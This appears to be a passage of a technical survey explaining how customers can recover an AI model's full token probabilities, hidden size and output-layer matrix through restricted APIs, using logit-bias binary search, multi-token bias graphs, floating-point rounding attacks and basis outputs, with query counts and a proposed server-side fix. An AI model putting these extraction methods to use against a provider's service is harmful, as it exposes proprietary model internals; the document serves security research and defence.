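For a BF16 model, a customer can make an approximate recovery exact. The customer finds w from one unbiased reply, adds it to each recovered log-probability, and rounds the result to the nearest BF16 value. For logits between 16 and 32, this removes any error below 0.0625. The k-per-query method's typical error is 0.0035, so the reference-token method's extra digits don't improve the result. FP32 values are too closely spaced for this rounding to help, so the recovery can't be more precise than the reply, which is rounded to roughly seven significant digits.

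Even an exact recovery reproduces the rounding in the model's BF16 logits. Neighbouring logits between 16 and 32 correspond to probabilities 13 percent apart, so the exact distribution contains many artificial ties and jumps.

All this assumes that the server converts logits to 32 bits before it adds the bias. If it added a bias of 100 in BF16, the biased logits would round to multiples of 0.5 and most of the differences between unlikely tokens would vanish. A customer can test for this by recovering the same token's probability with two different biases and comparing the results.

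### When identical requests return different numbers

A recovery combines thousands of replies, and the methods so far treat them as if they all came from the same logits. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's APIs returned different results for the same query. They model such an API as having n slightly different copies of the distribution, perhaps from n machines with different hardware. Each reply comes from one of these copies, chosen at random.

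To tell the copies apart, the customer leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased. Biases on other tokens don't affect the gap between these two tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose copy A has the toy logits 3, 1, 0 and −2, while copy B has 3.01, 1, 0 and −2.02. The customer has top-3 access and raises "fish" by 10. Copy A returns −5.008 for "Paris" and −7.008 for "the", a gap of 2.00. Copy B returns −4.978 and −6.988, a gap of 2.01. The customer groups the replies by this gap and builds the distribution from one copy's replies.

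Two of the k places in each reply now go to unbiased tokens. That leaves k − 2 for new tokens, so covering the vocabulary takes v/(k − 2) batches. If all n copies answer equally often, the customer must send each batch n times on average before the chosen copy answers, so the total is nv/(k − 2) queries. With four copies, 100,000 tokens and k = 5, that is about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000. With k = 20, it is about 22,000.

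This works only if the copies are few and stay the same throughout the recovery. Later research casts doubt on the first condition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to other customers' requests, which the server processes in the same batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounded sums depend on that order. In one experiment, 1,000 identical requests to an open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. When the engineers switched to routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A single machine can therefore behave like many copies, and the mix of copies changes with the server's load.

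Commercial APIs vary too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. Zhang and colleagues inferred that GPT-4.1's logits are in BF16. If so, the gap between two logits can take only certain values, so two copies can easily have the same gap between their top tokens and still differ elsewhere. Sorting responses by that gap would then mix the two copies without any warning.

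Finlayson and colleagues used their sorting method to collect nearly 6,000 distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated a hidden size of 4,600 to 4,650, although they thought the true figure was 4,096. They suggest that errors in their code or OpenAI's had corrupted some of the outputs. Some distributions may also have unintentionally combined outputs from several copies of the model, which could inflate the estimate in the same way.

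In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running four open models in BF16 on four kinds of chips, 50 times per configuration, and recording the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. For a token with a probability near one half, a 5-point change shifts its logit by about 0.2 relative to the rest. That is more than the typical error of even the top-1 method, so the 23 bits that Carlini and colleagues measured apply to a server whose logits don't vary between queries.

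Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, although probabilities near 0 hardly moved. If a logit changes by a small amount δ, the token's probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is tiny when p is tiny, but its log-probability still changes by almost δ. A rare token's recovered probability is therefore just as uncertain, in relative terms, as a common one's. The variation also grew with batch size, so a busy server probably gives noisier recoveries.

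The second condition, that the copies stay the same, is met more often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* followed 189 endpoints (individual models at individual providers) with hourly queries and flagged 37 likely changes, none of them at OpenAI. That averages 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a recovery that takes a day would coincide with a change about once in 420 attempts. The researchers flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

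Before choosing a method, a customer can send the same unbiased query a hundred times and look at the gaps between several pairs of top tokens. If the same few combinations of gaps recur, sorting is reasonable. If nearly every reply is different, sending each batch several times and averaging each token's gap to the reference token makes more sense. The random part of the error falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many queries. With k = 5, repeating every batch four times takes 100,000 queries, fewer than sorting four copies would take.

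## Can the distribution be recovered when only the chosen token is returned?

The distribution can still be recovered if the API accepts a logit bias. After Carlini's team reported their attack, OpenAI's log-probabilities no longer reflected biases, but at temperature zero a large enough bias still changes which token is chosen. Methods that rely on this need roughly 15 to 40 times as many queries as the reference-token method with top-5 access, because a single token gives much less information than five log-probabilities.

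### Searching for one gap at a time

Let R be the token with the highest logit before any bias, and add b to the logit of token i alone. Every other token still ranks below R, so the top token is i if z_i + b > z_R, and R otherwise. The gap z_R − z_i is therefore the bias above which i becomes the top token.

Morris and colleagues use binary search to find the gap between the top token's logit and token i's. They start with a small bias on token i and double it until the API returns token i, then keep halving the interval that must contain the gap. Carlini and colleagues skip the doubling and start with the interval from 0 to B, the largest bias the API accepts.

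In the toy model, "fish" lies 5 below "Paris". With B = 100, "fish" wins with biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. It then loses at 3.125 and 4.688, wins at 5.469 and 5.078, and loses at 4.883 and 4.980. After these ten queries, the gap must lie between 4.980 and 5.078. The midpoint, 5.029, is 0.029 too high, so the estimated probability of "fish" is about 3 percent too low.

Each query halves the interval, so shrinking it from a width of B to a width of ε takes log2(B/ε) queries per token. With B = 100, that is 10 queries for a width of 0.1 and 27 for a width of one millionth. Chen and Gong ran the search on a small model with a 512-token vocabulary, stopping at a width of 2⁻²¹. They needed about 14,020 queries for the 511 tokens other than R, or 27.4 per token, which is close to the 27.6 that the formula predicts.

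The version with doubling doesn't require knowing B, and it can take fewer queries for tokens close to the top. But the version Morris and colleagues print resets the lower end of the interval to zero once the doubling stops. The last bias that failed is already a valid lower end, and keeping it saves one query for nearly every token.

To turn gaps into probabilities, the customer needs the gaps of all v tokens, unless the API still returns log p_R for a request without a bias. Some purposes require much less than the full list. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's calibration with a single biased query per question.

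The search fails for a token that lies more than B below R, because even the largest bias can't raise it above R. The customer can extend the range to 2B by also subtracting B from the leading tokens. This requires a separate bias for every token that would still outrank the target, and an API that limits the number of biases may not allow enough. A token more than 2B below R is out of reach. These range limits hardly matter at B = 100, where Carlini and colleagues found every token within reach for most models on the prompts they used. They would matter on an API with a much smaller B, such as 4, where even "fish" would need the extension.

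### Why not just sample?

Morris and colleagues compared binary search, their own method, with counting random samples on a copy of Llama-2 that they ran themselves. They restricted binary search to argmax replies and one bias at a time. They judged each recovered distribution by how well their inversion model could reconstruct the hidden prompt from it. Binary search produced useful distributions in fewer queries than sampling. They attribute this to the information in very unlikely words, which random samples almost never contain.

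Estimating a token's probability p by counting how often it is sampled takes about (1 − p)/(p·r²) samples for a typical relative error of r. For a 10 percent error, that is 19 samples for "Paris", about 17,600 for "fish", and 100 million for a token with a probability of one in a million. Binary search reaches the same precision in about ten queries for any of these tokens.

The one advantage of sampling is that every sample contributes to the estimates of all tokens at once. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so ten queries per token come to 320,000. With that many samples, the estimates are accurate to within 10 percent only for tokens with probabilities above about 0.0003. Sampling is better for someone who wants only the few most probable tokens.

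### Biasing many tokens in one query

In binary search, each reply is one of two tokens, so it answers one yes-or-no question. If the customer biases N tokens at once, the reply could be any of them or R. Carlini and colleagues developed two methods that exploit this.

Suppose token k wins. Its biased score is then at least as high as that of every other token j:

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

One reply gives N such inequalities. The customer starts with an interval for each logit, sets each bias so that the token would tie with R if its logit were at the midpoint of its interval, and uses the reply to narrow the intervals. In the toy model, the true logits relative to "Paris" are −2 for "the", −3 for "a" and −5 for "fish". In this example, the customer knows at first only that each lies between −10 and 0.

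| Query | Bias on "the" | Bias on "a" | Bias on "fish" | Winner | New inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | the | the ≥ −5, a ≤ the, fish ≤ the |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | a | a ≥ −5, the ≤ a + 2.5, fish ≤ a |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | the | the ≥ −2.5, fish ≤ the − 2.5 |

The interval for "fish" has shrunk even though "fish" has never been returned. The third reply shows that "fish" is at least 2.5 below "the", and "the" can't be above 0, so "fish" is at most −2.5. The customer gets this bound by combining two inequalities, but with 300 tokens and hundreds of replies, there are far too many combinations to try by hand.

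Carlini and colleagues turn the task into finding shortest paths on a graph whose points are tokens. When token k wins, the inequality rearranges to z_j − z_k ≤ b_k − b_j, and the customer draws an arrow from k to j with length b_k − b_j. (The paper's formula for these lengths swaps the winner and loser.) If several replies give arrows from k to j, only the shortest matters. The starting intervals also become arrows.

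Following two arrows in a row adds their inequalities, so the length of any path from R to i is an upper limit on z_i − z_R. The shortest path gives the tightest limit, because setting every logit to its shortest distance from R satisfies all the inequalities. Similarly, the shortest path from i back to R gives the lower limit. For "fish", the shortest path from R goes from "Paris" to "the" (length 0) and then to "fish" (length −2.5).

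The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm finds all these distances in a number of steps that grows with N³. For N = 300 that is 27 million steps, which Carlini and colleagues believe take about as long as an API reply, or less. Each reply changes only N arrows, so in practice a few passes are enough to update the intervals. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the customer repeats the procedure on about 333 batches of 300, which can run in parallel.

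The method relies on all replies coming from the same logits. If the server's logits vary between identical requests, two replies can contradict each other. The graph then contains a loop of negative length, and no set of logits satisfies every inequality. A customer could lengthen each arrow by the expected variation, but this widens the intervals. Small variations affect plain binary search less, because replies are unreliable only for biases close to the true gap. Further halving of the interval does not reduce its error below about the size of the variation.

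### Choosing better thresholds

Midpoint biases are the right choice for one token but work poorly for many. Suppose each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval. Each token then has an even chance of scoring above R. The API returns R only if all N tokens score below it, which has a probability of 2⁻ᴺ. For N = 300 this is less than one in 10⁹⁰, so the API practically never returns R, although that result would lower the upper limits of all 300 tokens at once. Tokens with narrow intervals are also rarely returned, since their biased scores can't rise far above R's.

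The improved method gives tokens smaller biases. If token i's logit, relative to R, lies between α_i and β_i, the customer sets

b_i = −(1 − c)α_i − cβ_i

This places the threshold at a fraction c of the way up the interval, and token i beats R only if its logit lies above that point. Each token falls short with probability c, and all N do so with probability c^N. Carlini and colleagues choose c so that R wins as often as it would if all N + 1 possible winners were equally likely:

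c^N = 1/(N + 1)

For N = 1 the solution is one half, which gives ordinary binary search. For N = 300 it is 0.981, close to the top of the interval. If the model returns R, the customer cuts the top 1.9 percent off all 300 intervals. If it returns token i, that token's logit must lie in the top 1.9 percent of its interval, so that interval becomes 53 times narrower.

The choice of c balances only R's chance of winning, so tokens with wide intervals still win more often than those with narrow ones. Carlini and colleagues suggest adjusting c, giving larger biases to tokens that haven't yet won, or computing biases that divide the remaining possibilities into equal parts. They didn't report results for these refinements.

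They measured the three methods in the same way as those that read log-probabilities.

| Method | Bits of precision | Relative error, one part in | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 7.2 | 150 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, midpoints | 15.7 | 53,000 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced | 18.0 | 260,000 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

For a token whose logit is 10 below the top one, errors of this size would change the recovered probability by about 7 percent, 0.02 percent and 0.004 percent. The balanced method is more precise than the log-probability formula that recovers k tokens per query, which reached 11.5 bits. But it needs 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method, which reached 23 bits.

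The bits in the table probably measure relative error. Halving an interval of width 100 ten times leaves an average error of 0.024, or between five and six bits of absolute precision. Binary search could reach 7.2 bits in ten queries if the experiment started from a narrower interval, or if the bits measure error relative to the size of the logit.

### How few queries could be enough?

Carlini and colleagues also derived a lower bound that applies to any argmax method, however clever. Assume that each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width B, independently of the others. Locating it to within ε means choosing one of B/ε possibilities, which takes log2(B/ε) bits of information. All v logits together take v times as much. A reply names one of about N tokens and so carries at most log2(N) bits. The number of queries per logit is therefore at least

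log2(B/ε) / log2(N)

If the 18 bits are absolute precision, the error is 2⁻¹⁸. With B = 100, the numerator is then 6.64 + 18 = 24.64, and with N = 300, the denominator is 8.23. The bound is therefore 3.0 queries per logit, while the balanced method needed 3.7. If the 18 bits are relative precision and the logits are around 10 in size, the bound is about 2.6. Under these assumptions, no method can reduce the balanced method's query count by more than about 30%.

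The number of simultaneous biases matters more. Allowing only ten would raise the bound to 7.4 queries per logit, and allowing a bias on every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would lower it to 1.5. With a single biased token, a reply carries at most one bit, and binary search is optimal for logits spread evenly over the range.

Real logits are neither uniform nor independent. Carlini and colleagues call uniformity the main unrealistic assumption and expect most logits to cluster around a typical value. If the logits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, each would carry 3.6 fewer bits, and the bound at 18 bits would fall from 3.0 to 2.6. The effect is small because clustering helps the customer guess roughly where a logit lies, but most queries go into finding its later digits.

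The number format can make a larger difference. A BF16 logit has only 65,536 possible values, so it carries at most 16 bits. In principle, fewer than two queries per logit could therefore recover the distribution exactly. The balanced method doesn't use this limit, because it treats every value in an interval as possible.

The weakest assumption is that the logits are independent. All v logits are computed from the d numbers in the hidden vector, through z = Wh, so they can't vary freely. A customer who knows nothing about W can make little use of this, so the bound is a reasonable estimate of the number of queries needed to recover the first distribution. Once the customer has basis outputs, the bound is far too high, because a few thousand gaps then determine all the others.

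Krystof Mitka studied the same problem in a 2024 bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente. The thesis has the same title as the paper by Carlini and colleagues. Mitka defines a class of algorithms that use only biases, studies their convergence and lower bounds, and proposes a new attack. The abstract describes the new attack as state of the art but gives no query counts or precision to compare with the balanced method's 3.7 queries and 18 bits.

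### How rounding reveals the common shift

All these methods recover the differences between logits but not the shift common to all logits. The rounding attack that Chen and Gong published in October 2026 also recovers the shift and, like binary search, needs only the identity of the chosen token.

Suppose the top token A has an unknown logit a between 16 and 32, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart. Just above 32 the spacing doubles, and the attack uses this change to locate a. The customer guesses a value p for a and adds 32 − p to A's logit, which makes it exactly 32 if the guess is right. They also bias a second token, T, by the same amount plus the gap between the two tokens' logits, so that the tokens would tie. The customer then adds another 2⁻¹⁹ to the logit of whichever token loses ties.

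If p is higher than a, both sums lie below 32, where the numbers are close enough together to represent the extra 2⁻¹⁹, so the token that received it wins. If p equals a, both sums round to 32 and that token loses. If p is below a, the sums are above 32, and the result depends on how the computer rounds halfway cases. As the guess moves down from a in steps of 2⁻¹⁹, the token loses, wins, wins and loses, and this pattern repeats every four steps. The customer finds where a falls in the pattern, then uses only guesses that differ from a by a multiple of four steps. For these guesses, the token wins if p is above a and loses otherwise, so an ordinary binary search finds a.

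| Step | Queries at most |
|---|---|
| Identify A without a bias, then suppress it to identify T | 2 |
| Search for the gap between A and T | 23 |
| Find out which of the two wins ties | 3 |
| Find the position of a in the four-step pattern | 3 |
| Search the remaining candidates for a | 21 |

These add up to 52 queries. A slightly different construction for negative logits needs at most 49. Chen and Gong also prove that, once the pair is chosen, any deterministic method restricted to replies of A or T needs at least 46 queries in the worst case to recover both logits and the tie rule. Their method uses 50 from the same starting point. If the customer knows that the logits are in BF16, while the server still adds biases in 32 bits, the lower bound falls to 15 because there are far fewer possible logit values.

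The bound assumes that the customer already knows a range containing the logits, and that the allowed biases can move them across a power of two. Chen and Gong tested how much this matters on 11 public models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts per model. They chose one range per model from the logits they observed on eight other prompts. The attack recovered both logits and the tie rule exactly in 504 of 704 cases, including every case inside the chosen range. Outside it, the attack returned 103 wrong answers and left 97 cases unresolved.

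Searching many ranges and trying up to eight pairs of tokens raised the total to 632 of 704, with no wrong answers. The other 72 cases came from two models and needed biases larger than 100. Chen and Gong ran this broader search on saved logits and also tested it with generation calls to one of the models, GPT-Neo. The search succeeded on all 64 prompts but took an average of 2,428 calls per prompt, so a customer who doesn't know the range can't count on finishing in 52 queries.

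The search needed fewer calls when there were only two candidate ranges. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, it recovered the logits for all 128 prompts through each of three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, with an average of 118.5 calls per prompt. Chen and Gong ran the servers themselves and say that how common the leak is in deployed services needs to be measured separately.

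For the attack to work on a commercial service, the service must also round each bias separately, add it to the logit in a single 32-bit operation, pick the highest score and always break ties in the same way. The logits must also stay the same from one query to the next. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from 1 to 4 on two small models, the attack still succeeded on all 16 prompts, but it found different logits for 15 of them. The logits changed by only a few times the spacing between adjacent 32-bit numbers, but the attack measures them to that precision. On a busy server that mixes requests into batches of varying size, there may be no fixed value to recover.

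Occasional wrong replies are easier to handle if the logits stay fixed. When Chen and Gong flipped 10 percent of the replies at random, the basic attack succeeded in only 17 of 2,520 simulated runs. Repeating each comparison until the evidence was strong enough raised the number of successes to 2,502 and used an average of 243 replies per run.

The common shift also helps to copy the model's last layer, because it supplies the shared row, which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proved can't be determined from probabilities. Chen and Gong recovered this row for a model with 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, which gave them the complete output matrix up to a change of coordinates in the hidden vector. They used only 1.8 percent of their queries to find the shift and the rest on binary searches for the gaps.

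The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Two sets of logits that differ only by a common shift then become identical, so no later query can distinguish them. Many programs already subtract the maximum to keep the exponentials in softmax from overflowing, but doing this after adding the bias doesn't fix the problem. In a test with 38,968 comparisons between shifted copies of the same logits, the original order gave different winners in 2,578. Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias removed all of these differences, while subtracting it afterward removed none.

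The fix has little effect on ordinary use. It changed none of the winners under 9,216 random biases. Under 3,168 biases chosen to fall close to a tie, it changed 369 winners, all in cases where rounding had produced an exact tie. Programs that also penalise repeated words need more care, because such penalties can depend on the absolute logits. A customer can still recover the distribution by binary search, because the fix preserves the gaps between logits.

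## How does the hidden size cut the number of queries?

The methods so far measure every token in the vocabulary for each new prompt. But a model computes all v logits from a hidden vector of only d numbers, so the logits depend heavily on one another. A customer who has recovered about d full distributions from a model can recover any later one by measuring about d tokens and calculating the rest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, the customer measures about 24 times fewer tokens per prompt.

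### Why all outputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace

The product z = Wh multiplies each column of W by one number from the hidden vector and adds up the results. With w_1, …, w_d for the columns,

z = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_d w_d

Only the multipliers h_1 to h_d depend on the prompt, so every logit vector is a mixture of the same d columns. The set of all such mixtures is the output subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. It has d dimensions if no column is a mixture of the others, and fewer otherwise.

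In the toy model with four tokens, the columns are (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, −2). For any prompt, the logits therefore satisfy "a" = "Paris" − "the" and "fish" = 3 × "Paris" − 5 × "the". If the logits of "Paris" and "the" are 5 and 3, then "a" has logit 5 − 3 = 2 and "fish" has logit 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0, as in the original table. Someone who knows these two rules needs to measure only two of the four tokens.

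APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but subtracting one from another removes the shared constant. If W_i is the row of W that belongs to token i, the log-ratio of token i to token 1 is

log(p_i / p_1) = z_i − z_1 = (W_i − W_1) · h

Each log-ratio is again the dot product of the hidden vector with a fixed vector of d numbers, so the vector of v − 1 log-ratios also lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

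Finlayson and colleagues prove the same for the probabilities themselves, using different definitions of addition and multiplication. To add two distributions, they multiply the probabilities token by token and rescale the products to sum to one. To multiply a distribution by a number, they raise each probability to that power and rescale. An ordinary average of two distributions usually lies outside the subspace, so the calculations below all use logarithms.

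Log-probabilities without any subtraction need one more dimension. If N is the sum of all the exponentials, then

log p = h_1 w_1 + … + h_d w_d − (log N) · (1, 1, …, 1)

The vector of ones acts as an extra column whose multiplier is −log N, so a collection of unadjusted log-probabilities can span up to d + 1 dimensions. A customer who forgets the subtraction would measure a hidden size one too large and need one more basis output.

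The proof assumes only that a single matrix multiplication turns h into logits, so it applies whatever network produces h. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, observe that language models with very different internals share this last step. They would like developers to replace it because, in the five model families they tested, 95 to 99 percent of the training signal, measured by its size, is lost when it passes back through this narrow layer. A non-linear replacement could remove the limit on the outputs, but Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, describes the standard layer as still the most popular choice.

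Some models depart from z = Wh by adding a fixed bias to each token's logit, which adds at most one dimension to the subspace. A soft cap on the logits is a more serious departure because it breaks the linear relation. The subspace would then be only an approximation, though a more accurate one for logits far below the cap.

### Measuring the hidden size

A customer who doesn't know d can find it by collecting outputs for different prompts until new ones stop adding dimensions. In exact arithmetic, this means computing the rank of a matrix with one output per column. Rounding pushes every output slightly out of the subspace, so the computed rank keeps growing. The usual remedy is to compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the outputs extend in each independent direction. The singular values that come from rounding are tiny compared with the rest, so Carlini and colleagues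 find the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and take its position as the hidden size.

For example, the open model Pythia-1.4B has a hidden size of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every output adds a new direction, so the outputs don't show the limit. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stays at 2,048. The automatic rule's estimate was within one of the true hidden size for five of six open models.

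| Model | Published hidden size | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

To explain the result for GPT-2 Small, Carlini and colleagues recorded its hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they also spanned only 757 directions. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. At the model's default 16-bit precision, rounding error hid these weaker directions. The measurement therefore gives the number of directions detectable at the model's precision, which is also the number of basis outputs a customer needs at that precision.

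The normalisation step before the output layer could also change the result. Most models with published designs use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale the hidden vector. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. In the models that Carlini and colleagues surveyed, it then adds a learned bias vector, which restores the dimension. To test which normalisation a model uses, they subtracted the average output over all prompts. This cancels the bias vector, so the measured size drops by one with LayerNorm and stays the same with RMSNorm. The drop appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

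OpenAI also allowed the group to measure the hidden size of its production models. They found 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. OpenAI also confirmed their results for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish the numbers.

Finlayson and colleagues tested their version on Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's hidden size. They treat their estimate of 4,600 to 4,650 for GPT-3.5 Turbo as an upper limit, because corrupted outputs can only add dimensions. They guessed that the true size is 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two. It would take 504 corrupted outputs to make a model of that size appear to have a hidden size of 4,600.

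That argument is weaker than it looks, because LLaMA models also have hidden sizes of 5,120 and 6,656, and babbage-002 has 1,536, none of which is a power of two. These are all multiples of 128, and so is 4,608, which is within the measured range. The unpublished figures wouldn't necessarily settle the question either, since the two groups tested different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Measuring the hidden size d takes fewer queries than recovering d full distributions. Carlini and colleagues point out that any subset of more than d tokens is enough. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, the customer can leave out about 95 percent of the tokens.

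Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate the hidden size without logit bias. Their method, NightVision, needs only the log-probability of each sampled token. They use strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, to make the model spread its probability over many tokens. They sample each prompt repeatedly at temperature 2, drop some of the prompts, and keep the tokens that appeared under all the others. They then put these tokens' log-probabilities in a matrix, estimate the hidden size from its singular values, and round the estimate to a multiple of 128.

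On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23 percent on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10 percent. For models with billions of parameters, the method took more than 200 billion tokens. It also can't supply basis outputs, because some tokens are too rare to be sampled.

### Recovering a distribution from d log-ratios

The method has a preparatory stage, which the customer completes once per model, and a short stage for each new prompt.

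In the preparatory stage, the customer recovers the full distributions for d different prompts with any of the earlier methods and converts them to log-ratios against token 1. The results, called basis outputs, form the columns of a matrix L with v − 1 rows. If one output is a linear combination of the others, the customer replaces it. Finlayson and colleagues use single-token prompts and keep collecting until 100 outputs have added nothing new, so they don't need to know d in advance.

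For a new prompt, the customer measures the log-ratios of only d tokens. Let r_S be the list of these measurements and L_S the d rows of L that belong to the same tokens. The customer solves

L_S x = r_S

for the d multipliers in x, and then computes all v − 1 log-ratios as

r = L x

Setting the log-ratio of token 1 to zero and applying softmax gives the probabilities.

The customer can do this without knowing W or any hidden vector. Let A be the matrix with rows W_i − W_1, and let the columns of H be the d hidden vectors behind the basis outputs. Then L = AH, and the new prompt's log-ratios are r = Ah. If the columns of H are linearly independent, h is a linear combination of them, so h = Hx for some x and r = AHx = Lx. The log-ratios of the d measured tokens determine x if the rows of L_S are also linearly independent.

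The customer needs the probabilities of d + 1 tokens to obtain d log-ratios, because each ratio compares another token with token 1. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* gives this number. Finlayson and colleagues write that the first d probabilities are enough, but those provide only d − 1 log-ratios, which leaves the system one equation short.

The customer can use the new prompt's most likely token, R, as the reference instead of token 1, because the basis outputs are complete and can be converted to log-ratios against any token. Each reply from the reference-token method already contains R and k − 1 other tokens. For d = 4,096, a recovery then takes 1,024 queries instead of 25,000 at k = 5, and 216 instead of about 5,260 at k = 20, plus one unbiased query in each case to identify R.

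The calculation is small compared with the work of collecting the basis. At four bytes per number, L takes up 1.6 gigabytes. Preparing L_S for repeated use takes about 46 billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds, and filling in each new distribution takes about 400 million multiplications. Because the basis requires d full recoveries, the method saves queries only for customers who need more than d distributions or can use a basis that someone else has collected.

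### An example with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The customer has recovered two full distributions and converted them to log-ratios against token 1. For tokens 2 to 5, these are (1, 0, 1, 2) for the first basis output and (0, 1, 1, −1) for the second. For a new prompt, the customer measures log-ratios of 0.5 for token 2 and −1 for token 3.

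The two equations are

1·x_1 + 0·x_2 = 0.5

0·x_1 + 1·x_2 = −1

so x_1 is 0.5 and x_2 is −1. The new output is half the first basis output minus the second. Token 4 therefore has a log-ratio of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and token 5 has 0.5·2 + 1 = 2.

| Token | First basis output | Second basis output | New log-ratio | How the customer knows it | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reference | 1.000 | 0.091 |
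| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Measured | 1.649 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Measured | 0.368 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Calculated | 0.607 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | Calculated | 7.389 | 0.671 |

The exponentials add up to 11.012, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Token 5, which the customer didn't measure, has two thirds of the probability.

The customer in this example also needs the third token's probability. From the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 alone, the customer can work out that x_1 is 0.5 but can't work out x_2. Requiring all the probabilities to add up to one still leaves two candidates for x_2, −1 and about 1.03. The first gives token 3 a probability of 0.033, and the second gives it 0.253.

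Using log-probabilities without subtracting the reference causes a different error. If the customer solves the same two equations with the raw log-probabilities of tokens 2 and 3, token 4 comes out at 0.126 instead of 0.055. Two basis outputs are too few because the raw values span three dimensions.

### Choosing which tokens to measure

Some sets of d tokens don't determine the answer. Suppose the customer measures tokens 2 and 3 against token 5, the most likely one. Their log-ratios are −1.5 and −3, and after the same change of reference the basis gives

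−x_1 + x_2 = −1.5

−2x_1 + 2x_2 = −3

The second equation is twice the first, so it adds no information. Measuring token 1 in place of token 3 solves the problem.

Tokens that are almost dependent are more dangerous, because the system still has a solution. Suppose a sixth token has log-ratios of 1 and 0.01 in the two basis outputs, and the customer measures tokens 2 and 6 against token 1. The second multiplier, x_2, is then the difference between the two measurements divided by 0.01. An error of 0.001 in the value for token 6 becomes an error of 0.1 in x_2, so the calculated probability of token 3 relative to token 1 is off by about 10 percent. Measuring token 3 directly with the same error would put it off by only 0.1 percent.

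*Better Language Model Inversion*, a paper on reconstructing hidden prompts, reports better results with a random set of d + 100 tokens than with the first d tokens in the vocabulary. It suggests that this may be because some of the first d tokens have almost dependent rows in W. Since the larger set gives more equations than unknowns, the customer finds the multipliers by least squares. The extra 100 tokens add only 25 queries at k = 5.

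A simple calculation suggests that a few extra tokens greatly reduce the worst errors. If L_S were a square matrix of 4,096 rows filled with independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would typically be around 0.016. With 100 more rows, that rises to about 0.8, so the worst errors shrink by a factor of about 50. Real output matrices are not random, so the gain could be smaller or larger. Since the customer knows the whole basis, they can compute the singular values for any candidate set of tokens before sending a query and choose a set that keeps errors small.

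Rounding on the server makes this choice more important. If the model computes its logits in BF16, rounding moves both the basis outputs and the new measurements out of the subspace, and solving the equations can magnify these errors. Finlayson and colleagues don't report how accurate their reconstructed distributions are, and the 23 bits that Carlini's group measured for direct recovery may not apply to them.

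Differences between copies of a model matter less if they arise before the output layer. The copies share the same W, so their outputs lie in the same subspace even when their hidden vectors differ slightly, and the customer can take one basis output from one copy and the next from another. But if a single basis output combines tokens from several copies, it may not correspond to any hidden vector.

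### When the basis goes out of date

The basis describes the output matrix W at the time of collection. If the provider changes W, the outputs move to a different subspace. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training. They tried to approximate an output from the version at step 120,000 with a linear combination of each version's basis outputs. The output fitted the basis from its own version but not those from the versions saved just before and after.

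Other changes leave the basis intact, so the customer can keep using it. If a provider adds hidden instructions to every prompt or retrains only the earlier layers, the logits change but W stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues infer what kind of update has taken place from whether W changed or only the logits did.

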